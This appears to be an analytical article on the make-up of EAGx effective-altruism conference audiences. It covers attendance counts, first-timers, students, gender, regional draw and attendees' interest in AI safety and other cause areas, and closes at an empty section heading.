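# Who attends EAGx conferences: first-timers, students, career stages and cause priorities

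## What EAGx is and how its attendees are counted

EAGx is a series of conferences about effective altruism, most of them regional and two or three days long. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and try to act on what they find. They group the problems they work on into cause areas, such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety (work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI). AI safety work has recently brought the movement much hostile publicity. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom", and *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, 2026) covers the movement amid accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism.

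The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, runs the EA Global conferences, mainly for people who are already acting on EA ideas. EAGx conferences are related events that members of the local EA community organize with CEA's funding and help. The "x" means the same as in TEDx.

The first two EAGx conferences took place on the same day, 30 April 2016, in Boston and Berkeley. Ten years later, CEA counted 67 of them and planned ten for 2026. The largest was Boston in 2022, with 935 attendees. CEA gives a total of over 24,500 attendees in 20 countries, but that figure includes 18 EA Summits, which are more introductory events that it has supported since 2024. The Summits drew 409 people in their pilot year and over 1,700 in 2025 and early 2026. Subtracting those attendees leaves roughly 22,400 for EAGx, or about 330 per conference.

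The total probably counts attendances rather than people, so somebody who went to Berlin three times counts three times. Boston's attendance record seems to exclude online events, since more than 1,300 people joined one edition of EAGxVirtual, but it is unclear whether the total excludes them too. CEA's count originally listed six editions of the Australian series, and was corrected after one of the series' organisers pointed out that there had been eight.

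### Who runs what, and for whom

A team that wants to hold an EAGx has to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). This was already the first stage in *Getting Started* (Heston, 2016), a guide for organisers from the first year of EAGx. The terms are clearest in CEA's *Apply now to be an EAGx event organizer*, a call for conferences in the second half of 2021. CEA wanted a core team of three or four people, interviewed them, and had them sign a formal agreement before they could use the brand. In return they got £14,500, free use of CEA's platforms, and mentoring. Budgets have grown a lot since then, but the arrangement is much the same. The grant for the 2024 conference in Sydney was £160,000, before travel support and staff costs. On the current form, CEA's *Apply to run an EAGx or EA Summit*, applicants name the region they plan to serve and estimate attendance, with 200 to 1,000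 given as the typical range for an EAGx.

The local team chooses the talks, decides on admissions and handles production. CEA provides funding, advice and the event app, and runs the feedback surveys. It also plays a small part in admissions. For the 2022 Berkeley conference, CEA trained the three organisers to judge applications and gave a second opinion on the difficult ones, according to their retrospective, *EAGxBerkeley 2022*. Each EAGx has its own admissions bar, so one conference may have more newcomers than another because different people applied or because the organisers admitted different people.

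On the event page for *EAGxAustralasia 2026*, held in Melbourne in November, the organisers welcomed both newcomers and people who already work in EA. They listed students planning their careers and young professionals first among those likely to benefit, followed by mid- and late-career professionals, aspiring founders, established EA staff and organisations looking to hire. The Delhi team described a similarly broad audience on its page for *EAGxIndia 2026*, and both teams gave priority to people from their own region.

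Further down both pages, in its standard answers to common questions, CEA says EAGx is primarily for people who are "familiar with the core ideas of effective altruism" and want to learn what to do with them. So the typical newcomer has probably read a book about EA or joined a student group, and is new to the conferences or to acting on the ideas rather than to EA itself.

CEA has at times deliberately sought young attendees. In its 2021 call, it tied the EAGx programme to its plans for that year, which were to focus recruitment on students and young professionals, "particularly from highly-ranked universities and underrepresented groups". A young audience at the conferences of that period would therefore partly reflect CEA's recruitment choices. The 2026 list of invitees is wider, but it doesn't show who attended.

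### From application to survey

A person passes through five steps between hearing of a conference and filling in a feedback form, and organisers can count people at each. Few publish all five counts. The fullest set comes from Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues, who ran EAGxAustralasia 2024 in Sydney. The table compares their figures with those in *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023*, the Berkeley retrospective, and *EAGxNYC 2023*, a retrospective by Arthur Malone's team on New York's first EA conference. A dash means the headline figures don't include a number for that step.

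| Account and place | Applied | Admitted | Registered | Came | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EAGxBerkeley 2022*, Oakland | 900 | – | 600 | 550–600 (estimate) | about a third of attendees |
| *EAGxNYC 2023*, New York | about 655 | about 540, plus 75 direct invitations | about 510 | – | – |
| *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023*, Melbourne | 361 | 317 | – | 279 | – |
| Loughhead and colleagues, Sydney 2024 | 371 | – | 278 | 259 | 127 |

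Applicants to the 2026 Melbourne conference filled in a form that took five to fifteen minutes and asked about their interests and engagement with EA. Organisers learn something from these forms about nearly everyone, including people who never turn up, but nothing about those who did not apply, some of whom wanted to. In 2025 the Australasian applications closed early by mistake and stayed closed for most of a day because the CEA staff who look after the website were in another time zone. Hutton, in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*, thinks the conference may have lost people as a result. The organising team also identified several scam applications that year from people seeking travel money, so a count of applications can overstate or understate how many people want to attend.

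The team then reviewed the student's application, promising a reply within ten working days. If the team had rejected the student, they would have appeared only in the count of applications. Reasons for rejection vary by event. In New York, most rejections were based on location because the team favoured locals. It also gave some preference to applicants from underrepresented groups. Some people skip this step, like the 75 whom the New York team invited directly.

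Once offered a place, the student still had to register, which took another five minutes and covered dietary needs, volunteering and an optional donation. Some people drop out at this step. In New York, some applicants took "register" to mean "apply" and thought they had already done it. Around 615 people there had been accepted or invited, and around 510 registered. The organisers had the impression that people from farther away cancelled more often, and that locals therefore made up a larger share of attendees than of the people admitted.

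The published figures also conflate registration with admission. The Berkeley organisers gave an "acceptance rate" of 67%, which is 600 registrants divided by 900 applicants. If anyone was accepted but did not register, the true acceptance rate was higher.

Attendance figures for EAGx conferences vary in reliability. In Sydney, 278 people registered and the organisers counted 259 collected badges, so 19 people registered but didn't come. This is about the best evidence available, though a collected badge doesn't show how long its owner stayed. In Oakland, many badges were never printed, and the organisers could only estimate turnout. Some people came to the New York conference without registering, and its team later wrote that it should have had a clearer way to track attendance.

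Some organisers publish only the number of applications and the number of attendees. Herbert's *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* opens with 906 applications and 517 attendees. At least 389 applicants did not attend, but the two totals alone don't show how many the team rejected, how many changed their minds and how many were ill.

### The surveys

After the conference, our student would have received a feedback survey from CEA, and a follow-up survey some months later. Fodor and Tidmarsh, two members of the EAGxAustralia 2023 committee, say the follow-up comes after six months, while CEA staff have mentioned intervals of three to six months. Most published facts about what attendees are like come from the first survey or from the application and registration forms.

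CEA designed the surveys to judge events. Attendees report how likely they are to recommend EAGx to a friend, how many one-on-one meetings they had, how many new connections they made, which experiences were most and least valuable, and what they plan to do next. On the Berkeley survey, they also reported how many people in the EA community they already knew well enough to ask for a favour, a rough gauge of how new they were. SEADS built its analysis of CEA's survey data from 2016 to 2020 around the likelihood-to-recommend score. The number of new connections usually gets the most weight, and CEA divides it by cost to compare events.

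Fodor and Tidmarsh see merit in this because the questions are easy to ask and the answers can be compared across places and years. But they object that attendees have to judge an event they have just enjoyed, run by a movement they believe in, and then predict their own behaviour. People who like EA conferences will tend to report that they are useful. CEA replied that it mainly looks for concrete changes of plan, such as a new job or a new collaborator, and that much of an event's value may come from a few cases. It has also found that attendees asked several months later often cannot remember their conversations.

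Those biases matter less for the question of who attends, because whether someone is a student does not depend on how much they liked the talks. The main problem is non-response. In Sydney, 127 of the 259 attendees filled in the form and 132 did not. Suppose 40 of the 127 had ticked "student" (an invented number). Scaling up to all attendees would give about 82 students. But if students were half as likely as everyone else to fill in the form, the real number would be about 124. With no assumption about the non-respondents, it could be anywhere from 40 to 172.

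CEA's analysis *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* uses survey answers from about 500 attendees, and it notes that its result could be wrong because people with unusually good or bad experiences may not have completed the survey. The six-month follow-up represents attendees even less well, since anyone who has drifted away from EA by then has little reason to reply.

### Definitions and denominators

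The word "first-timer" has at least three meanings. EAGx Nordics ran *EAGxNewbie*, an online workshop for "first-timers" ahead of the 2026 conference, and meant people coming to their first EAGxNordics. Elsewhere the word can mean someone at their first EAGx anywhere, or at their first EA conference of any kind. A Swede who has been to EA Global in London three times and to EAGxBerlin once is a first-timer only in the Nordic sense. For the same group of attendees, the Nordic meaning gives the highest count and the last meaning gives the lowest. Organisers often don't specify which meaning they are using. Loughhead and colleagues list first-timers in their headline table with no definition beside it. A first-timer also isn't necessarily new to EA, since many people follow the movement for years before they go to a conference.

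Career stage is even harder to compare across events. One team reports how many attendees are students and another reports average age, but a 25-year-old could be a doctoral student or three years into a job. *EANZ Summit 2025 Retrospective*, which covers a small New Zealand event, uses the category "Working (0-5 years)", which is close to what others call early-career but not necessarily the same. Itces some people twice for career stage, such as those both employed and self-employed, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. For prior experience of EA, it counts each person once, in the most advanced category they ticked. Both choices are sensible, but the resulting figures can't go side by side in a chart.

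Organisers also base their percentages on different groups of people. Most report gender, but the New York team reported it for accepted applicants, based on their pronouns, while Loughhead and colleagues reported it for survey respondents. Hutton used attendee records in 2025 and found that about a quarter of people had left gender blank and about a quarter had left pronouns blank, but far fewer had left both blank. Hutton merged the two fields, but expressed doubt that this was best practice. A difference between any two of these conferences could therefore come from who attended or from how they were counted.

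The 279 people at EAGxAustralia 2023 included 56 invited speakers. Speakers are mostly further on in their careers than their audience, so counting them as attendees makes the conference look more senior.

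## What organisers report: first-timers, students and where people come from

### First-timers

Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues report that 26% of the 127 people who answered the feedback survey for the 2024 Sydney conference, or about 33 people, were first-timers. That share applies to all attendees only if respondents were typical of the other 132, who didn't answer. The true share could be anywhere from 13% (33 of 259), if none of the non-respondents were first-timers, to 64% (165 of 259), if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey can't rule out a true share of 40%, which would require only slightly more than half of the non-respondents to be first-timers.

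At EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025, the reported share was twice as high. Herbert, who led the team, writes that 53% of attendees were at their first EAGx. The meaning of "first" is clear here, but it's unclear whether the 53% is of all attendees or only of those who answered the survey. Herbert took the share of women from the survey, which 159 of the 517 attendees answered, and probably took this figure from it too. If so, it represents about 84 people, and by the same arithmetic as for Sydney, the share among all attendees could be anywhere from 16% to 85%.

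It's hard to say whether these figures are too high or too low. Herbert suspects that people who came because of an advertisement, and who were probably newer to EA, were less likely to fill in the form. If so, 53% is too low, and Sydney's 26% may be too. But people who have filled in the form after several earlier conferences may not bother to do it again, which would make the figures too high.

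Herbert's team had hired an agency to run Instagram ads, and applications rose from 570 in 2024 to 906, but the ads probably account for only a minority of the newcomers. After seeing an ad, 709 people left an email address, but only 30 to 40 followed the links in the team's emails to the application page. Herbert guesses that the ads led to between 35 and 105 applications. The top of that range looks high next to 40 clicks, though some people may have found the page by themselves later. Even if all 105 applicants were newcomers who got in and attended, they would be well under half of the roughly 270 first-timers that a share of 53% implies. The Dutch group's introductory course seems a likelier source, since completions rose by 140% that year.

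The Boston conference of April 2022 probably had an even newer audience, but the only figure is a target. In *EAGxBoston 2022*, Ahmid, Gil and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had hoped 60% to 75% of attendees would be "new" or "inexperienced". This was a reasonable hope because no EA conference had taken place in the United States since 2019, and they estimated that about 1,500 students there had completed an introductory or in-depth EA course in the meantime. They later reported that many attendees had never been to an event before. Some of this was a backlog from the pandemic, so Boston is a poor guide to a normal year.

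The online conferences have no target for first-timers. The organisers of EAGxVirtual in 2022 and 2023 said only that it was the first EA conference for "many" participants. Attendance was about 900 in 2022 and over 1,300 in 2023, so "many" could mean 200 or 1,000. The admissions rule suggests a high share, because the organisers announced in *Save the date EAGxVirtual 2023* (2023) that they would not judge applicants on their knowledge of EA or their past involvement, whereas most in-person teams do.

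In 2025 CEA replaced EAGxVirtual with EA Connect, which has a very similar format but, as CEA staff explained in *Save the date EA Connect 2025* (2025), is not an EAGx because CEA runs it directly. Two weeks before the event it had over 3,000 registrations, and in *EA Connect 2025* (2025) CEA expected more than 1,500 of those people to be new to EA itself, which is a stricter test than being new to its conferences. CEA also split the programme into one path for people who had never attended an EA Global or EAGx and another for those who had, and put anyone it had accepted to either since 2022 on the second path. EAGx organisers could check admissions records in the same way to get a decent count of first-timers without relying on who fills in a form.

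### Students and career stage

Organisers rarely include the share of students in their headline figures. They report ages or impressions instead, so readers have to guess how many attendees were students.

*EAGxBerkeley 2022* reports an average age of 25.6 at the December 2022 conference in Oakland, based on a survey that about a third of attendees answered. The average doesn't show what share of attendees were students. Some attendees found the crowd young. One wrote "It's too young. Let's get retired people in here", and another spent a lot of time fielding requests for advice from very junior students.

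The Boston team assumed when planning that most potential attendees would be US college students. In New York, a year later, the organisers concluded from their feedback that attendees skewed towards young people, men and people who work in tech. They had considered making *EAGxNYC 2023* a conference for students, because the city has a huge student population and few of its colleges had an active EA group. They dropped the idea for lack of time and ran a standard EAGx for people already active in EA.

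The evidence about students at the Amsterdam conference is indirect. The team put up posters on Dutch university campuses, and attendees complained that the December date clashed with exams. A few attendees at other conferences are younger than university students. Hutton writes that the 2025 Australasian team let children between 10 and 18 attend on request, and the Oakland organisers had to think about how minors would share hotel rooms.

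*EANZ Summit 2025 Retrospective* reports a count of career stages, though for an EA Summit in New Zealand rather than an EAGx. Of the 67 people in the data, more chose "Working (0-5 years)" than any other stage. The summit was more introductory than an EAGx, so this result is a reason not to assume that students are the largest group at every EAGx. But it is weak evidence, because the summit had only 70 participants, half of them from Christchurch.

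First-timers also aren't always young. Sarah Bouchie, the chief executive of the charity Helen Keller Intl, spoke in Amsterdam at her first EAGx. The 53% who were first-timers include her as well as any undergraduates who had just finished the introductory course.

### Women

The table sets out the main published shares. A dash means that the organisers' accounts give no share.

| Conference | Size | Whom the shares describe | First-timers | Women |
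|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, April 2022 | 950 registered | Survey respondents | – | 27% |
| Boston, April 2022 | 950 registered | Attendees, from their application forms | – | about 45% |
| Oakland, December 2022 | 550–600 came (estimate) | Probably survey respondents | – | – (50–60% men) |
| New York, August 2023 | about 510 registered | Accepted applicants, by pronouns | – | 31% (15% undeclared) |
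| Sydney, November 2024 | 259 came | 127 survey respondents | 26% | 27% |
| Amsterdam, December 2025 | 517 came | 159 survey respondents (probably, for first-timers) | 53% | 35% |

The two rows for Boston describe the same conference. Ahmid and colleagues worried that they had failed to attract women when they saw that only 26.64% of survey respondents were women. They then checked the attendees' application forms and found that about 45% of attendees were women.

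The organisers weren't sure how to explain the gap. They suggested that the survey sample might be male-skewed by coincidence, that men might be more willing to fill in the form, or that something in the form made women stop sooner. Coincidence is the least likely of these, because a share of 26.64% requires at least 214 answers, and with that many, chance alone would almost never turn 45% into 27%. Everyone had been asked to fill in the form in silence at the end of the conference. The first question got 935 answers, but some later ones got only about 50. The organisers thought it unlikely that women had skipped the closing session or failed to turn up, so it seems most likely that women gave up on the form earlier than men did.

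CEA's *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026) also gives 935 as the record attendance for Boston, so that figure may be a count of survey answers. The organisers reported a total cost of $484,882 and a cost per attendee of $535.78, which implies 905 attendees. The difference is small, but it shows that even the best-known attendance figure is imprecise.

Boston is the only case here where somebody checked a survey against a fuller record, and the survey missed a large share of the women. That is a reason for caution about the 27% in Sydney. By the same arithmetic as for first-timers, the true share there could be anywhere between 13% and 64%, and no published check narrows that range. The fall from 40% of respondents in Utrecht to 35% in Amsterdam the following year may not be real. With 159 respondents out of 517, random variation alone could move the Amsterdam figure by about six points in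 either direction, and the Utrecht figure has its own error.

New York's figure doesn't depend on the survey, but 15% of accepted applicants gave no pronouns. If the gender split among them matched that of the other accepted applicants, about 36% of those accepted were women. Early on, fewer than 30% of applicants had given pronouns other than "he/him", so the team did more outreach to underrepresented groups. They also debated whether to favour applicants from these groups in admissions. Some women in the discussion objected that a lower bar could leave women feeling they hadn't earned their place. The team still gave some preference, reasoning that its reviewers could see applicants' identities and might be unconsciously biased.

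The two counts from application forms give about 45% women in Boston and between 31% and 46% in New York. Both are above Sydney's 27%, and it would be reasonable to trust them more.

### Local, regional and online audiences

Most EAGx conferences draw attendees from their own region because the organisers want them to. Ollie Base, who worked on CEA's events team, wrote in a comment on *Upcoming EA conferences in 2023 (and 2022)* (2022) that EAGx events primarily serve the region they are in, so organisers don't expect many applicants to need visas. This was partly a new policy, as CEA had accepted people from further afield to EAGxOxford earlier in 2022, when there were fewer conferences around the world.

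The New York team favoured locals because other EAGx teams did the same, and because EA Global was coming to Boston two months later and would serve a more international audience. Admitting locals also saved money on travel grants, which the team's budget could barely cover.

The New York team strongly preferred local applicants, but this preference had less effect than the team had hoped. By its rough estimate, locals were about a third of the people it admitted and between a third and a half of those who came. Many New Yorkers applied late (about 24% of all applications arrived in the last four days), and while the team waited for them, it kept qualified people from elsewhere on a waiting list. Many of those it later accepted didn't come, probably in some cases because the offer arrived too late.

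EAGxOxford took place the weekend before EAGxBoston, so the Boston organisers gave priority to people from the Americas and pointed British and European applicants to Oxford. They made exceptions for people with particular expertise and for those about to move to the United States. They estimate that about 30 people went to both conferences. They also sent applicants who needed a visa for either country to Oxford, because American visas were slower and more expensive at the time. The American audience in Boston is therefore weak evidence of who wanted to attend.

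The Amsterdam conference drew people from a wider area. EA Netherlands, the national group that organised it, especially encouraged people from the Benelux countries, Britain and the rest of western Europe to apply. It also welcomed people from elsewhere in Europe and from Turkey, particularly if they had no conference nearby. Herbert says the 517 attendees came "from across Europe" but does not break the figure down by country.

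Ethnicity varies with where attendees come from. The Oakland attendees were predominantly white, while CEA noted that people of colour were the majority at EAGxSingapore, EAGxLatAm and EAGxIndia. CEA's analysis was mostly about its own 2022 conferences and gave no percentages for these three. The majority is unsurprising when most people at a conference in India are from India, and "people of colour" is too broad a category to be much use there. One reader of the analysis made a similar complaint about "Asian", which covers about three-fifths of humanity. The finding does show that Oakland and Boston are not representative of EAGx conferences in general.

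Online conferences draw people from many more countries than in-person ones. EAGxVirtual had participants from 75 countries in 2022. The next year, the first 600 applications came from over 70 countries, according to *EAGxVirtual*, an update the organisers published before the event. *EAGxVirtual 2024* again advertised participants from more than 75 countries. That event was free, while a ticket in Amsterdam cost around €120, and online participants don't need a visa or a flight. But the number of countries doesn't show how many people came from each. An event with 900 people from 75 countries averages 12 per country, yet a large majority could be from Britain and America.

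### Help for newcomers

An EAGx can confuse people who have only been to ordinary conferences. Much of its value is supposed to come from one-on-one meetings, which attendees arrange by messaging strangers through the Swapcard app. A newcomer who only attends the talks misses most of that value. Hutton lists explaining these meetings to first-timers, who may not read the handbook, as an open problem.

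Several teams have tried a workshop for first-timers before the conference. EAGx Nordics held a voluntary one online in 2026, where attendees could work out their goals, set up a Swapcard profile and learn how to ask for meetings, and 20 people came. *Curious about EAGxVirtual* (Sasha Berezhnoi, 2023) describes a similar session with a planning worksheet. In 2023, the EAGxVirtual organisers also asked experienced community members to reply to first-timers' messages.

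In Sydney in 2024, about one attendee in ten signed up for a buddy scheme through a separate online form. For the 2025 conference, Hutton's team asked about it on the registration form instead, and a third of registrants said yes. They could ask for a more experienced buddy, a less experienced one, or anybody. A team member matched them by hand, mostly on experience, and left each pair to arrange a meeting.

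Feedback was positive overall, but a significant number of pairs never met, usually because one of the two was ill or absent, or because the person giving the feedback had never got in touch. More people like the idea of a buddy than will write to one, and some of the jump from a tenth to a third is probably because ticking a box is easier than finding a form.

The New York team was more hands-on. While reading applications, it flagged people who seemed likely to make good mentors or to benefit from one, and sent out lists of names. One mentor received a list of fifteen people and invited them all to a one-hour group meeting early in the conference. Most came, and the mentor thought it a much better use of time than separate conversations. It also led to more productive individual meetings afterwards. A group meeting like this looks like a sensible answer to the complaint from Oakland about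 too many requests from junior students.

Some newcomers don't have a good time. In Oakland, some attendees felt that others talked down to them or didn't take them seriously, and one commenter asked for more to be done to help first-timers feel comfortable. Some attendees in New York doubted whether they were qualified to be there. In Amsterdam, the organisers forgot to schedule the usual meetups for people of colour, queer people and neurodivergent people, which Herbert counts among the conference's failures.

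The average scores don't show any of this, because a few miserable people barely change them. Attendees rated how welcome they felt at 4.56 out of 5 in Boston, 4.54 in Sydney and 4.4 in Oakland.

The 2025 Australasian conference had 242 attendees. Hutton knows of at least one who had a bad experience because they were out of their depth, after the team took a chance on their last-minute application. But several other people who were new to EA had a very positive time, and a stricter admissions bar might have kept them out too. Hutton's team hasn't decided where to set the bar and has asked other organisers for advice.

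## Studies of attendees: engagement, career stage and cause priorities

Organisers' figures cover only attendees, so they can't show how attendees differ from people interested in EA who don't attend. Fodor and Tidmarsh asked both groups the same questions around EAGxAustralia 2023, the Melbourne conference they helped to run.

### A comparison with people who stayed away

In the weeks before the conference, Fodor and Tidmarsh emailed a 21-question survey to about 300 successful applicants. They closed it on the Friday night before the conference weekend so that nothing people heard there could affect their answers. The control group was people who had some contact with EA in Australia but did not attend. Fodor and Tidmarsh recruited them in October and November through a mailing list, Facebook groups and personal invitations, and also wrote to accepted applicants who had not attended.

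Between March and May 2024, the researchers asked everyone the same questions again. People who finished got a specially designed sticker and $50 to give to a charity of their choice. Even so, about 42% of each group dropped out, which left 38 attendees (about 14% of the people who came to the conference) and 40 controls.

The two groups differed from the start. The table lists the statistically significant differences that Fodor and Tidmarsh found, with donations in Australian dollars.

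| Measure at the first survey | Attendees | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| EA events attended in the past six months | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| People in EA they knew well enough to ask a favour | 12.9 | 4.9 |
| Donations to EA causes in the past six months | $839 | $2,430 |
| How recently they had volunteered for EA (0–5) | 2.46 | 1.43 |
| How recently they had applied for an EA grant (0–5) | 2.19 | 0.43 |
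| How recently they had applied for an EA job (0–5) | 2.41 | 0.55 |
| Importance of EA principles in their lives (five-point scale) | 3.27 | 3.00 |
| Priority they gave to building the EA movement (0–4) | 2.19 | 1.78 |

The rows on volunteering, grants and jobs measure how recently people had done something, not how often. The scale runs from 0 for "never", through 1 for more than six months ago, to 5 for the past day. Everyone who had applied for a job at an EA organisation scored at least 1, so the control group's average of 0.55 means that at least 45% of the group had never applied. At least 48% of attendees had applied at some time, and the real share was probably a lot higher. The grants row is harder to interpret, since some attendees may have counted their request for travel support to this conference.

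The gaps in friends and donations depend heavily on a few people. One member of the control group reported 200 EA friends in the first survey and 100 in the second. Fodor and Tidmarsh attributed this to bad guessing and replaced both answers with 5.2, the control group's average at the follow-up. With the 200 left in, the control group's starting average would have been about 9.8 instead of 4.9. Replacing it was reasonable, but an average that one person can double isn't a very good measure. Outliers also raised the average for the same question in *EAGxBerkeley 2022*, where the organisers in Oakland report 15.4, or 10 without the outliers.

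Donations have a similar problem. Some Australians give once a year, near the end of the financial year in June, and a few large donors in the control group seem to have done so. When Fodor and Tidmarsh excluded these donors to check a later result, the difference between the two groups' changes in donations fell from $1,306 to $341. Judging from that drop, the same few people also account for more than half of the starting gap. Without them, the control group's starting average would be about $1,550 at most, still well above the other group's $839.

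### Were the attendees younger?

Fodor and Tidmarsh think the control group was probably older than the attendees, with more professionals and fewer students. Professionals earn more, so they can donate more, but they have less time for events and volunteering and less reason to apply for jobs and grants. The two organisers conclude from this that EAGx audiences probably include a larger share of young people and students than the wider EA community.

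They couldn't check this because they hadn't asked respondents their age or occupation. They wanted to keep the survey short and had no particular hypothesis about age, though they later thought a simple question or two would have been useful.

Most of the gaps could have other explanations. People with a lot of EA friends are more likely to hear about a conference and to know someone else going. One attendee, a molecular biologist, argued in reply to the study that a conference takes time and money, so it selects for people who have both and are already more involved. A 45-year-old accountant who wants to move into charity work has as much reason as a student to apply for EA jobs and to attend a conference full of recruiters.

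The donations are the best evidence for the age explanation. Attendees gave about a third as much as the control group, although they said that EA mattered slightly more in their lives. If they had differed only in being keener on EA, they should have given more, so the obvious explanation is that they had less money. But students aren't the only people with less money. Someone who leaves a well-paid job to work for a charity might also donate less, and EA encourages people to consider such moves. Another reader of the study described giving up "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) to work on biosecurity.

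The survey gives decent evidence that attendees had lower incomes. Fodor and Tidmarsh also infer that attendees were young, which is probably right, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from bank balances and job applications. The organisers' separate *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023* includes a demographic breakdown of attendees and speakers, which is a more direct way to check whether the audience was young. It doesn't cover people on the mailing list, so it can't show whether attendees were younger than those who didn't attend.

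The choice of respondents may also have exaggerated the difference. The first survey went to successful applicants, so it may have missed some of the invited speakers, who tend to be more senior. The control group isn't representative of the wider EA community, because its response rate was much lower than the attendees' and people who answer a long survey about a conference they didn't attend are likely to be unusually committed.

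It's also unclear how far the results apply outside Australia. One reader suggested that very involved people in Europe or North America have many conferences to choose from, while those in Australia go to EAGx because the alternatives are far away. If so, Australian attendees may be more involved in EA than attendees elsewhere.

Six months after the conference, neither group's attitudes or behaviour had changed much. The groups' changes differed significantly only in donations, a difference that Fodor and Tidmarsh think came from the timing of annual gifts. CEA staff replied that the sample was very likely too small to support firm conclusions, and that most of the questions weren't about the changes of plan that EAGx mainly aims for.

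### Ranking AI safety against other causes

Most of the EAGx evidence on AI safety is about attendees' interest in it, which is easy to confuse with ranking it first among causes or working on it. A biology student could go to every AI talk out of curiosity, think that global health should get most of the movement's money, and work on neither.

The Australian survey comes closest to a ranking. Fodor and Tidmarsh asked how much of a priority the EA movement should give to each of eight causes, among them AI risk, global poverty, animal welfare, climate change and nuclear security. The answers ran from 0 to 4:

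- 0: not a priority, or insufficiently familiar
- 1: low priority
- 2: moderate priority
- 3: high priority
- 4: top priority

This scale has two drawbacks as a measure of what attendees favour. The bottom answer combines people who reject a cause with people who have barely heard of it, so a conference with many newcomers could have a low average for AI risk even if few attendees opposed it. People could also give a 4 to as many causes as they liked, so if somebody called AI risk, animal welfare and global poverty all top priorities, their ratings don't show which one they favour most.

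Movement building is the only cause for which Fodor and Tidmarsh report a significant difference between the groups at the start. With eight causes to compare, at least one gap that strong would appear by chance about one time in ten. They chart the ratings for AI risk but don't give the averages in the text.

Attendees could have been noticeably keener on AI safety than the control group even though the study found no significant difference on AI risk. The gap in movement building was 0.41 points. If ratings of AI risk varied from person to person about as much as ratings of movement building, a gap of less than about a third of a point would not have been significant in a sample of this size.

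Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of 2024 EA Survey results, found that engagement with EA was by far the strongest predictor of the causes people favour. Highly engaged respondents gave higher ratings to AI risks, animal welfare and movement building, while less engaged respondents were keener on climate change and global health. Being a student made little difference to their priorities.

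If the Melbourne attendees were more engaged than the control group, one would expect them to rate movement building higher, and it wouldn't be surprising if they rated AI risk higher too. Their age and student status wouldn't explain much of either difference.

The EA Survey covers people across the movement, many of whom have presumably never been to an EAGx, so its percentages can't stand in for a conference's. About 35% of its respondents called AI risks a top priority, and about 30% said the same of global health and poverty. They too could choose several causes. Rethink Priorities found that only AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since they entered the survey, so ratings from a 2023 conference would probably understate support for AI safety today.

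### Interest in AI safety

The clearest report of attendees' interests comes from the longer retrospective on EAGxNYC, where the organisers write that declared interest in AI safety and governance "far outpaced other EA cause areas". They had to look for experienced AI speakers at short notice to meet the demand. They give no percentages, so the size of the lead is unknown.

The New York team thought interest may have been so lopsided because it hadn't announced its speakers and talks in advance. Announcing some of the talks on other subjects earlier, it thought, might have attracted more people interested in them. One organiser, replying to comments on *EAGxNYC 2023*, said that asking applicants about their interests sooner would have helped the team match its talks to the audience.

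Scheduling can also affect the mix of causes. One venue the team considered was free only on dates that clashed with the Animal and Vegan Advocacy Summit, which could have drawn away a large part of the audience interested in animals. The organisers considered focusing the conference on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be a priority, but decided against it.

The Oakland organisers focused the programme heavily on AI because the San Francisco Bay Area has many AI safety organisations, which gave them many interested applicants and nearby speakers. Some attendees said that talking to AI safety and governance researchers was the most valuable part of the conference. Others thought it was too focused on AI. Several wanted a way to tell who was mainly interested in AI safety and who cared more about other causes, which suggests that many of each attended.

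A programme like Oakland's is poor evidence of what EAGx attendees in general care about. The AI safety organisations attract applicants, the applicants give organisers a reason to schedule more AI talks, and those talks make the next conference more attractive to the same people. The Bay Area is also among the least typical places in the world for cause priorities.

The organisers of EAGxCambridge in 2023 aimed to cover a wide range of causes but thought they had failed. The conference had nine talks and workshops on AI and fifteen on the EA movement itself, but only four each on animals, global health and biosecurity. One reader who works in global health found this a bit heartbreaking, and imagined that the share of attendees who cared about the subject was larger than its share of the talks.

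The imbalance came mostly from the invitations, which had nothing to do with what attendees wanted. Someone from the AI safety field had joined the team to help with content, and halfway through, the team leader asked them to specialise in AI. The leader divided their time among all the other causes and the rest of the conference. When the programme looked thin, the team sent out a large batch of invitations from lists that by then included a lot of AI people. It invited 23 speakers on AI and 14 on global health, and about 40% of each group were interested.

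The closest thing to a published breakdown by cause for 2025 is Timmerman's *Mapping the EA Community*, an analysis of attendee profiles from Amsterdam. Timmerman used software to pick out the causes, places and organisations that people mentioned. The results are in charts, and the commentary beside them gives no counts or percentages. Its only comment on AI is that "AI strategy is getting popular", which is better read as an impression because an analysis of a single conference can't show a trend.

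The analysis covers 650 "attendees", but Herbert counted 517. Some of the profiles may belong to people who registered but didn't come, or Herbert's count may leave out some speakers and volunteers. If 517 includes everyone who came, at least a fifth of the profiles belong to people who weren't there.

Mentions of a cause would be a poor guide to attendees' priorities even if the counts were perfectly accurate. People write these profiles to attract one-on-one meetings, so they list what they can help with and what they want to discuss. Someone who writes "I left AI policy to work on farmed animals" mentions AI but prioritizes farmed animals. Timmerman says that the chart of top causes mixes attendees' experience with their interests, and that the simpler of the two extraction methods overestimates causes because it picks up nearly every proper noun.

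A separate chart in the same analysis avoids some of this. It uses keywords that attendees chose from a fixed list, with one set for what they know about and another for what interests them. Timmerman compares the two to find subjects that interest many attendees but that few know about. This is the most useful part of the analysis because it separates people who want to learn about a subject from those who already know it, but it doesn't show which subject each attendee considers most important.

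Feedback from the 2025 Australasian conference is weak evidence that AI doesn't dominate everywhere. Hutton lists the six sessions that attendees most often named as particularly good, and none has AI in its title. They were about turning theory into practice, mental health, businesses that donate their profits, aid to the Pacific, mid-career changes and policy advocacy. But attendees could only choose from the sessions on offer, and their choices may reflect the quality of the speakers as well as interest in the subjects. Hutton's team asked the third of registrants who joined the buddy scheme which causes interested them most, and a tally of their answers would be better evidence.

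### Working on it

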